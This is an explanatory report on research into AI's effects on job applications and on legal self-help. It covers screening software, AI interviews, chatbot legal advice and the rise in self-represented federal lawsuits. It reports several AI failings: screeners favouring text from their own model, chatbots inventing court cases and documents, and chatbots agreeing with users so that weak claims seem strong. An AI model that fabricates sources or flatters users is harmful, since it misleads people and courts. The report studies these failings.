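*Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a randomized trial with nearly half a million people who joined an online labour market in the summer of 2021. For half of them, software underlined spelling, grammar and style mistakes in their profile, which served as their résumé, and suggested corrections. The software didn't write anything itself.

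About 195,000 of these jobseekers completed a profile and were approved by the platform. Within a month, 3.3% of those with the tool had found work, compared with 3.1% of those without it, a relative increase of 8% (plausible range 3% to 13%). The tool improved spelling only among people in the bottom half of spellers, so it narrowed the gap in how well people wrote.

Good writing could help applicants by making their skills easier to see, or because employers treat it as evidence of ability. In the second case, the tool would have led employers to hire worse workers, and they should have been disappointed. But Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), an earlier draft of the same paper, reports that employers privately rated workers in both groups at 8.84 out of ten on average, which suggests that the tool made good workers easier to recognize.

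But the trial couldn't show whether the extra hires came at other applicants' expense. The software also only edited what people had written, whereas a chatbot can write the whole application.

### Why a tailored letter used to mean something

A signal is something that takes money or effort to produce, or is hard to fake, and from which others infer quality or effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that signals can work in hiring only if they take more money or effort for weak applicants to produce than for strong ones.

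Suppose an employer can't tell strong applicants from weak ones, and that looking strong is worth $20 to an applicant because it raises the chance of getting the job. A letter tailored to the job costs a strong applicant $10 of time and effort. It costs a weak applicant $30, because they have to work harder to understand what the job involves. Strong applicants will write the letter and weak ones won't bother, so the employer can trust it. In general, a signal separates the two groups if

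cost to the strong < benefit of looking strong < cost to the weak

If an AI assistant cuts the cost of a tailored letter to $1 for everyone, strong and weak applicants will both send one. Each letter may be as good as the best ones used to be, but the employer can't use it to tell who is strong. Strong applicants lose the advantage they used to pay $10 for, and weak applicants no longer reveal that they are weak by sending a generic letter.

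### What happened on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect in 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, from January 2021 to July 2024. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used an AI model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it responded to the job, and used the site's click records to estimate roughly how long the applicant had spent on it.

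Before ChatGPT, applicants spent about a minute and a half on the average application, but a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the chance of getting the job as much as a $26 cut in price. Employers had good reason to favor better-tailored proposals, because the people who wrote them had usually spent longer on them and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Clear English and a list of relevant skills made no detectable difference by themselves, which may be why a spelling tool could help jobseekers without misleading anyone.

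In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones people spent longest on tended to score lowest. A high score also stopped predicting who would do the job well. By the middle of 2024, employers valued one standard deviation of extra tailoring the same as a price cut of only $15. They valued a similar improvement in the worker's reputation on the site at $46, up from $28. Employers seem to have begun relying less on what applicants write and more on their past work, which favours established freelancers over able newcomers.

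ChatGPT also changed how quickly freelancers could work and which jobs employers posted. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals.

| | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
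| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total benefit | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit | up by less than 1% |

The most able workers lose out because they tend to charge more, and employers rely on price when they have little else to judge by. Visible characteristics such as reputation and country explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, so employers are about as well off as before, and workers bear nearly all the loss.

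The simulation is an extreme case, because proposals still had some influence on hiring in 2024. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also studied Freelancer.com and agrees that cover letters became less informative, but it found no evidence of a change in overall hiring rates or wages. The two papers could both be right, since averages can stay the same while different people get the jobs. If employers were relying more on price, as the model predicts, the lowest bidder should win more often, but the share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%. This may only be because the average number of applicants per job rose from 29 to 63. The shift from strong to weak workers is plausible but still a prediction.

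### Software that reads what software wrote

An employer who receives 63 polished proposals has a reason to use software to read them. Surveys have found that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

AI screening tools may rate an application differently depending on which AI model wrote it. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) took ten real job advertisements and 50 real CVs for each. They had 11 AI models write a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of those models then acted as screeners, producing 414,000 scores.

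Screeners consistently rated letters by some models above those by others for the same candidate. They gave higher ratings to letters that stuck closely to the job advertisement and were easy to read. In the worst combination, the stronger half of the candidates used a small model that can run on a laptop and the weaker half used a better one. About two of the 25 stronger candidates then fell out of the top half because of the choice of model, and about two more because of random variation in the scores.

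Pagan and colleagues worry that this penalizes people who can't afford good AI. They probably overstate the problem, because someone without a subscription is more likely to use a free chatbot than to run a small model at home. The preferences also became much weaker when screeners saw the CV along with the letter. But when a strong candidate does lose a place this way, neither the candidate nor the employer will ever find out why.

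Applicants who write everything themselves may do worse still. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models prefer résumés they wrote to equivalent ones written by people, using 2,245 résumés from before generative AI was widely used. According to Pagan and colleagues' summary, the models chose their own version 67% to 82% of the time, and applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. If employers' systems behave this way, applicants will need an AI assistant to avoid falling behind.

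### Interviews with an AI

Employers can also rely less on the letter and more on something harder to fake, such as a conversation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision based on the interview and a standardized test.

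After AI interviews, 9.73% of applicants received a job offer, compared with 8.70% after human interviews, a difference of about one offer per hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to start a job and stay at least a month. The recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They think the AI collected more useful information because its interviews were more consistent. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

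Weaker applicants may have gained most. After AI interviews, recruiters gave fewer low scores and more medium scores, but not more high scores. This suggests the AI helped borderline applicants show they were good enough. These applicants could all benefit because recruiters judged each person against a fixed standard, not against the other applicants.

Most applicants accepted the AI interviewer. They rated AI and human interviews about equally, and fewer reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3% versus 6.0%). However, 5% ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected 7% of AI interviews.

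When the firm let applicants choose between the AI and a human, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research with the same firm, which found that offering a choice helps employers and highly skilled applicants but hurts less experienced ones. A likely reason is that recruiters can learn something from the choice that applicants didn't mean to reveal.

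AI interviews also let employers ask for more of applicants' time without spending much more of their own. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four positions and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes. Only 1,108 completed it. At 35 minutes each, they spent about 650 hours in total, while the employer's software did the interviewing. Finishing the interview may show real interest in the job, as a tailored letter once did, but a parent with two jobs may be just as interested and have less time for it.

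### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants rarely know whether software has rejected them, which makes such rejections hard to challenge. The most important test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company that supplies hiring software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

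In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and federal disability law to go ahead, Claims Journal reports. One claim is that Workday's software treats signs such as employment gaps as a stand-in for illness. Workday denies the allegations and says its software looks only at qualifications and doesn't make hiring decisions.

The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which the court provisionally let proceed as a group action in May 2025. The plaintiffs also want to represent wider classes that could include millions of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and break up the group bringing the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on March 9, 2027. The court hasn't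 decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues that its customers choose which features to switch on and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That is a reasonable point, because most applications fail with or without AI. Workday further argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. But a rejected applicant has an email at most, while the employer and its supplier hold the records. An AI assistant can help the applicant write a complaint but can't supply those records.

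Widely shared software could also weaken applicants' outside options. Suppose someone applies to ten employers and has a 20% chance of passing each one's screening. If the employers judge independently, the chance of passing at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

If all ten use the same software with the same settings, they all reach the same decision, and the chance is only 20%. The actual chance will usually be somewhere in between, since employers configure the software differently and want different things.

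A right to human review might help. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the research, cites two studies in which applicants thought more highly of an employer when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. This doesn't show how often the manager would change the decision.

### Who holds more power afterwards?

AI has probably helped weaker applicants catch up with stronger ones, especially weaker applicants who could do the job but wrote badly. This gain lasts only as long as employers keep using tests that AI helps with. Strong applicants with a good track record have lost little and may even benefit as employers rely more on track records. Able people without a track record lose most, because a carefully written application was one of the few ways they could stand out.

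Writing better applications in less time doesn't create more jobs, so applicants as a group have gained much less. On Freelancer.com, an application's chance of success fell by 55% after ChatGPT's release, as more people applied and each sent more applications. The clearest gain for applicants as a group came from the AI interviews in the Philippines, where the employer chose the tool and set the standard.

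Employers have lost a useful source of information and have more applications to read, which is a real burden, particularly for small firms without good screening software. But employers see all the candidates, while each applicant sees only their own result. Employers can also replace a test that has stopped working, and applicants then have to adapt to the new one. Overall, power seems to have shifted towards employers.

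Competition for workers limits employers' ability to require AI interviews. Three quarters of the applicants in *Better Together* never completed the AI interview, and an employer that requires one when its rivals don't may lose the applicants with the most other offers.

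## How well do AI tools help people with legal problems?

A tenant facing eviction has one case to win, while a rejected job applicant can try another employer. Without a lawyer, the tenant has to recognise that the problem is legal, find the rule and the deadline, gather evidence, write the court papers, respond to whatever the landlord files and speak at the hearing.

A mistake at any step can lose the case. Tenants who miss the deadline for answering an eviction lawsuit often lose automatically, according to the Stanford Legal Design Lab, and some first hear of the lawsuit when the sheriff warns them that they are about to lose their home. If an assistant gets each of the six steps right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets everything right is only

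0.9⁶ = 53%

If an assistant handles each step of a legal case correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has an 83% chance of getting all six steps right. That figure understates the chance of a sound case, because some mistakes don't matter and courts forgive others. But an assistant that is usually right can still leave many people with a flawed case.

### What the tools can do

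Some of the best evidence on what people ask chatbots comes from the UK. In the winter of 2025–26, the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 16% had used a chatbot for help with their dispute, and 77 people shared their conversations. Many asked about their rights over a deposit, a refund or a dismissal, or wanted a letter written or improved. One person asked for a phone script after a bailiff contacted them about tax on a home they had left months earlier. Another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

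General chatbots can help with most steps of dealing with a legal problem, on almost any subject. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) suggests that AI may help people recognise that a problem is legal. For example, a tenant who asks how to get rid of mould may learn that the landlord has to deal with it. Chatbots also draft documents quickly, and according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), self-representation in US federal courts has risen most in the kinds of lawsuit that need a lot of drafting. Chatbots help less with getting evidence that a landlord holds or answering a judge's questions at a hearing.

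Public bodies and legal aid groups have worked on narrower tools. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) describes chatbots for self-represented litigants in Alaska and British Columbia, and *Judge AI* (2026) mentions two for low-income people in Arizona, one for evictions and one for marijuana cases. A narrow tool can use local rules that a lawyer has checked, but it won't help someone in another state or with a different problem.

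Dedicated self-help services try to cover more. Courtroom5, a company whose founders had both gone through lawsuits without a lawyer, offers a free app inside ChatGPT. According to *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* (Ebron, 2026), the app identifies possible claims, works out deadlines and suggests the next two or three steps. The deadline calculator launched with 15 states, and the app doesn't handle criminal, immigration or bankruptcy cases. If ChatGPT answers from general knowledge instead of calling the app, users have to notice and ask for Courtroom5 by name. The company has had more than 12,000 users, but that number doesn't show how well the service works.

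### The facts people leave out

People without legal training often leave out facts that a chatbot needs. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes and then describe it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 87% of the details that the dispute depended on. Other students included 68%, although their messages were almost as long. The sample is tiny, but the result is unsurprising, since people who don't know the legal rule can't tell which facts matter.

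A lawyer given an incomplete case would ask for the missing facts. When Zhang and colleagues gave such cases to three advanced AI models, only 4% to 7% of the replies mentioned that facts were missing, and 34% to 41% went straight to predicting the verdict.

Telling AI models to ask users for missing facts helps, but only partly. The main test used 432 Chinese civil judgments and ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Even when required to ask a question and allowed a second attempt, the best model, Claude Opus 5, asked a useful one in only 74% of cases. After asking questions, the models still predicted verdicts about 24% less well, on average, than when they had the full facts from the start. An AI model played the user, and a real person might give vaguer answers.

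American lawyers noticed the same weakness when Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each about immigration, foreclosure or personal injury. Some chatbots failed to ask car accident victims about neurological injuries, which people often overlook because they "just focus on broken bones". When users wanted to stop the foreclosure sale of their home, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 recommended ways to do it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney wanted to know about the homeowner's finances first. Stopping the sale may be worthwhile if it gives the owner time to sell for a higher price, but someone who can't afford the house either way may gain little from it.

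The attorneys found problems in every area they reviewed, though they liked some things, such as lists of places to get help. Their review was small, and they didn't compare the tools' advice with advice from lawyers. Some of the worst mistakes also came from weaker models, such as an early, small DeepSeek model that told users to submit documents that don't exist.

Exam scores can hide these problems because an exam question supplies the facts and often the possible answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but its written answers scored only 0.447 out of 1 for correctness. Choosing from a list is clearly easier, although the 0.447 came from an automated measure, so it doesn't mean that more than half the written answers were wrong.

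### When professionals use the tools

The best trial on public benefits tested caseworkers rather than claimants. In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 people at Los Angeles nonprofits who help others apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A randomly chosen control group saw only the questions, while the rest also saw simulated chatbot suggestions, which the researchers wrote themselves so they could control how many were wrong.

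| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but wrong suggestions did a lot of harm. On the questions caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut the share who answered correctly by two thirds. Caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, they were right only 65% of the time when every suggestion was correct, up from 22% without help.

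A real chatbot designed for these caseworkers would have scored between 76% and 82% on the same sets of questions. A claimant who copied its answers would have done much better than the average caseworker working alone. This is a good argument for letting claimants use such tools directly, although each question, like the task in the Argentine trial, came with the relevant facts.

Trials in legal work have also mostly involved people with legal training. In a 2025 trial, Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students realistic legal tasks to do with or without AI. Both AI tools made students more productive on most tasks. Work done with OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, contained more invented material than work done without AI, while work done with a tool that looked up legal sources contained about as little. In a field study by Chien and Kim, about 90% of the legal aid staff who tried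 paid AI tools said they became more productive. That figure reflects the staff's own judgment and doesn't measure client outcomes.

These results can still matter for people without lawyers, since a legal aid office that works faster can take on more clients. But the trials don't show how well a tenant would do with the same tool, because tenants often can't tell, as law students usually can, whether a draft contains the necessary parts of a claim.

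### Invented citations

The best-known failure of legal AI is the citation of a court case that doesn't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

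Most people caught submitting fake cases have no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October; 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Law360 Canada found that self-represented litigants accounted for 87 of 111 Canadian decisions. These numbers don't show which group makes mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI. They also leave out fake cases that no judge noticed.

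The problem seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

Courts often let self-represented litigants off with a warning, but American courts fined at least 24 of them over their use of AI between mid-2023 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. One was Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach who was suing an Oklahoma school district. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes his motion, which accused the district's lawyers of making false claims and cited fictitious cases. The district asked for $7,000, and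 the judge fined him $500. Among American lawyers in the database whose entries include a dollar figure, the median is $3,000, though that includes awards of the other side's legal fees.

Even a small fine can be hard to pay for someone who couldn't afford a lawyer. If fake citations make the judge distrust the rest of the argument, that may hurt the person more than the fine.

Lay users are less able to catch these mistakes, especially the subtler ones. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes what it takes to find each kind. Anyone can use a free online search to check whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it carefully, and checking whether a later court overturned it usually requires a paid database. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice that a brief has dropped a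 strong argument or conceded a point unnecessarily. Hicks cites a recent test in which even the strongest models sometimes made such mistakes. As models improve, fake cases may largely disappear, leaving the errors that only a lawyer would spot.

### How much help the law allows

In most US states, anyone can give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer can apply the law to a particular person's situation. A website operator can publish the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit. If the operator also tells a tenant that her landlord has missed the deadline and drafts her lawsuit, that may be practising law without a licence.

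Chatbots now routinely give legal advice. Escher and colleagues turned 65 court rulings on unlicensed practice of law into requests for legal help and put them to 23 models. They classified 58% of the 26,910 replies as advice reserved for lawyers, and newer models gave such advice more often. Claude Fable 5's rate was 36 percentage points higher than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped a principle telling its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. The exact rates are uncertain because the AI model that classified the replies often disagreed with human reviewers. The rates also don't measure how often the advice was wrong.

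The rule conflicts with what makes advice safe. A chatbot that asks which state a tenant lives in, when they moved out and what the lease says is more likely to answer correctly, but its answer is also more clearly legal advice. In the audit, 21 of the 23 models gave reserved advice more often when the user named a state. A chatbot that gave only general information would obey the rule, but the tenant would have to work out alone how that information applies to their case, which is the hardest part.

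Courts have not yet settled whether the rule applies to chatbots. The insurer's lawsuit in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and ChatGPT's answer was yes, according to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*. The insurer alleges that she then fired her lawyers and filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help.

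OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't practise law because it is a tool and not a person. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) points out that Nippon sued under an Illinois law that covers unlicensed persons, rather than a newer one that bans corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending in October 2026. The complaint about the advice came from the insurer, not from the person who received it.

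Legislators could settle the question themselves. In 1999 a federal court found that a program for writing wills and similar documents was practising law in Texas, and the state legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. A New York bill would instead let users sue for damages when a chatbot gives substantive advice reserved for lawyers or other licensed professionals, and a disclaimer wouldn't protect the company, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The bill went to the state senate's rules committee in June 2026 and hasn't passed.

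The US Federal Trade Commission has focused on what companies promise. DoNotPay advertised its service as a "robot lawyer", and the agency objected that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the agency ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. This approach protects customers from false advertising but lets companies offer legal help that they describe honestly.

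### Who else can read the conversation?

What a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice is normally confidential. People tell chatbots much the same things, including doubts about their own case, and their opponents in lawsuits have started to ask courts for the transcripts. An employee who tells ChatGPT that they were probably dismissed for lateness, and later sues for discrimination, could lose the case because of that conversation.

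Two federal rulings from February 2026 differed on whether a person's conversations with an AI stay private. A New York judge held that a man accused of securities fraud couldn't keep his conversations with Claude private, since Claude isn't a lawyer and he hadn't used it at his lawyer's direction. A Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT records of a woman who was representing herself in a discrimination case, under a doctrine that covers material people prepare for a lawsuit. The rulings may be compatible, because the woman was acting as her own lawyer. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice long before going to court can't safely assume that the conversation will stay private.

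The risk is greatest for immigrants. Escher and colleagues found that several current models asked users whether they or a relative had been deported. A lawyer would also need to know this but would have a duty to keep it secret.

### Lawyers for the rich, chatbots for the poor?

The case for strict limits is that people can't judge legal advice before they rely on it and can't undo some mistakes. Someone who misses a deadline in a deportation case may never get another chance. A client can complain to the bar about a bad lawyer or sue for malpractice, but a chatbot user has no such clear remedy. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that free and cheap AI tools have "betrayed" so many people representing themselves.

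The case against strict limits is that most people who need a lawyer don't get one. *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* (Hagan and Groff, 2024) cites a 2022 report that found low-income Americans receive no help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Licensing rules also protect lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues favour enforcing these rules, but they acknowledge research showing that lawyers file more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a year.

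Legal help therefore already has two tiers, and people in the lower one often get no help at all. Suppose that 20 out of 100 tenants have a lawyer and win 60% of the time, while the other 80 have no help and win 20% of the time, for a total of 28 wins. If chatbots raise the chance of winning without a lawyer to 30%, and five tenants drop their lawyers to save money, the total rises to 34.5. There are still two tiers, and the five who switched are worse off in court, but tenants as a group win more cases. If the same five switch but bad advice lowers the chance of winning without a lawyer to 15%, the total falls to about 22.

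So the objection is strongest if chatbots are worse than no help, or if many people use them instead of a lawyer they could have had. The British survey is somewhat reassuring on the second point. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% of them relied on the chatbot alone. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34% versus 45%), but the survey doesn't establish whether the chatbot was the reason.

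Many of those who most need help aren't using chatbots. Users in the survey were younger than non-users and more likely to be employed. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE warns that the digital gap could deepen the justice gap (Hilborne, 2026, *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*). That could happen even if chatbots give excellent advice, particularly if governments treat them as a reason to spend less on legal aid.

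Regulators could set different limits on AI tools for different legal problems. Escher and colleagues suggest that clearing an old criminal record is a promising use of AI because the goal is obvious and the procedure is simple. Claiming back a deposit may be similar in places with clear rules, and a tenant who gets it wrong will usually lose only the money. An immigration case is much riskier because an application can draw attention to someone without legal status and lead to their deportation.

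## Did people without lawyers win more often once they had chatbots?

In US federal courts, people without lawyers still win about as rarely as they did before ChatGPT. But many more of them now sue, so more probably get something, mostly through settlements.

The evidence comes from two studies of court records. Shah and Levy covered more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal 2005 onwards. *The New Pro Se*, by Cohen-Sasson, covered about 2.8 million cases filed between fiscal 2008 and 2025 ("pro se" is the American legal term for representing oneself). Both studies excluded prisoners' cases.

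### Who is suing

Before ChatGPT, about 23,000 federal civil cases a year involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that this number rose to 27,370 in fiscal 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer barely changed.

Almost all of the increase came from people bringing cases. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 39,167 cases in 2025, about twice the yearly average before ChatGPT. Cases with a self-represented defendant fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896.

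Shah and Levy also ranked 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before ChatGPT, then split the list into a "simple" half, which included civil rights and employment discrimination, and a "complex" half, which included patents and product liability. The self-represented share rose sharply among simple cases but hardly changed among complex ones. One likely reason is that writing a good complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, is a larger part of the work in a simple case. The courts publish standard complaint forms for types that make up 63% of the simple cases, but for none of the complex ones.

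The rise was also widespread. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

### Why cheaper drafting brings in new cases

Shah and Levy explain the pattern with a model in which people can do legal work themselves, much as they can cook instead of eating out. Someone with a claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or do nothing. Let R be what they expect to recover with a lawyer, S what they expect to recover alone, e the cost of their own time and effort if they sue alone, and p the lawyer's price. If they sue, they hire a lawyer when

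R − S + e ≥ p

The left side is the lawyer's value to them, which is the extra money they would win plus the effort they would save by hiring one. They do nothing if suing would not be worth the money and effort either with a lawyer or without one.

Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000. A worker with a strong claim expects to recover $8,000 with the lawyer and $4,000 alone, and suing alone would take effort the worker values at $1,500. The lawyer would add $4,000 to the recovery and save the $1,500 of effort. That total of $5,500 is more than the fee, so the worker hires the lawyer. An AI assistant then raises what the worker would recover alone to $4,500 and cuts the effort to $500. The lawyer is now worth only $4,000 to the worker, which is less than the fee, so the worker sues alone.

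A second worker expects to recover $4,000 with a lawyer and $1,000 alone. Before AI, hiring the lawyer would leave this worker $1,000 worse off and suing alone would leave them $500 worse off, so the worker does nothing. If an assistant cuts the effort of suing alone to the equivalent of $500, the worker would come out $500 ahead, and so sues.

Both workers are better off with AI. But the average recovery per case has fallen from $8,000 to $2,750, because one worker gave up a lawyer and the other brought a weaker claim. Average results in court can therefore get worse even when everyone who sues is better off.

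The court records suggest most of the new plaintiffs resemble the second worker. If AI had mainly led people to drop their lawyers, the number of cases with lawyers should have fallen noticeably, but it didn't. Shah and Levy point out that new clients could have replaced those who left, so the records don't rule out that explanation.

### Was AI the cause?

Both studies looked for signs of AI in the text of the complaints. Shah and Levy ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms seem to be rare. It flagged 1% of complaints in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be from 13% to 24%.

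That sample includes complaints filed by lawyers, and probably too many of them, because it comes from a public archive filled largely by lawyers, journalists and researchers who upload the documents they read. The 18% therefore shows that AI writing has become common in federal complaints, but it doesn't measure how common AI writing is among people without lawyers.

Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other federal laws. He scored each one on three features of AI prose (sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse and a varied vocabulary) and flagged those that ranked high on the three combined. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so the increase in the flagged share is a better measure of AI use than the share itself. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among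 free-form complaints and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI text.

The method measures style, so it will miss people who rewrote a chatbot's text and flag some who write that way without one. The share it flagged closely followed the number of ChatGPT users. This supports the method only weakly, since any two things that grow steadily over the same three years will appear closely related.

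Neither study can prove that AI caused the rise in lawsuits, because everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no group without it for comparison. Higher lawyers' fees could also explain the rise. In Shah and Levy's model, people choosing between hiring a lawyer and suing alone respond the same way whether the lawyer's fee rises by $1,000 or an AI assistant makes the lawyer worth $1,000 less to them. But higher fees would also have reduced the number of cases with lawyers, and that number did not fall.

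AI would explain the timing of the increase, the types of case and the spread across states well, but its size less well. Self-represented plaintiffs have filed about 6,400 cases a quarter since ChatGPT's release, compared with 4,150 before, so more than a third of the recent cases are extra. The rise in visible AI writing could account for less than half of the extra cases. Many people may have used AI in ways that leave no trace, such as asking whether they had a claim, but something else could also have contributed.

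### More cases with similar results

Recent cases are hard to judge because many haven't finished. Suppose half of all cases end in dismissal after six months and the other half in a settlement after 18 months. A researcher who looks at cases filed a year ago will see only the dismissals and may conclude that every case fails.

Shah and Levy avoid this by including only cases at least 180 days old and counting only what happened in the first 180 days of each. The table shows the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within that time.

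| Outcome within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of the cases hasn't noticeably changed. This is somewhat surprising, since one would expect cheaper lawsuits to attract weaker claims. But their method leaves out cases that last longer than 180 days, which probably include many of the strongest.

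When more people sue and the success rate stays stable, more people succeed. The number of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to over 4,000 by mid-2025. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. There were two or three additional dismissals for each additional settlement.

We can't tell how much those settlements were worth. The court data record that a case settled, but not whether the plaintiff got $200 or $20,000. They also leave out disputes that ended before anyone filed a lawsuit.

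### Complaints that look better and do worse

Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. He compared flagged complaints with unflagged ones from the same period, leaving out those on court forms. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with about six legal citations per thousand words versus 4.4 in the others. But among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered the complaint (47.8% versus 39.0%).

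Plaintiffs with flagged complaints did not win more often. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones (about three of 47) and 8.4% of the unflagged ones (about 28 of 333). There were far too few wins to tell which group was more likely to win.

Cohen-Sasson suggests three explanations for the dismissals. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and a chatbot can add citations more easily than it can find the facts that matter. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker claims. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak case may come to think it is strong. Court records don't let him separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. Better questions from an assistant would help with missing facts but wouldn't fix a claim that has no legal basis.

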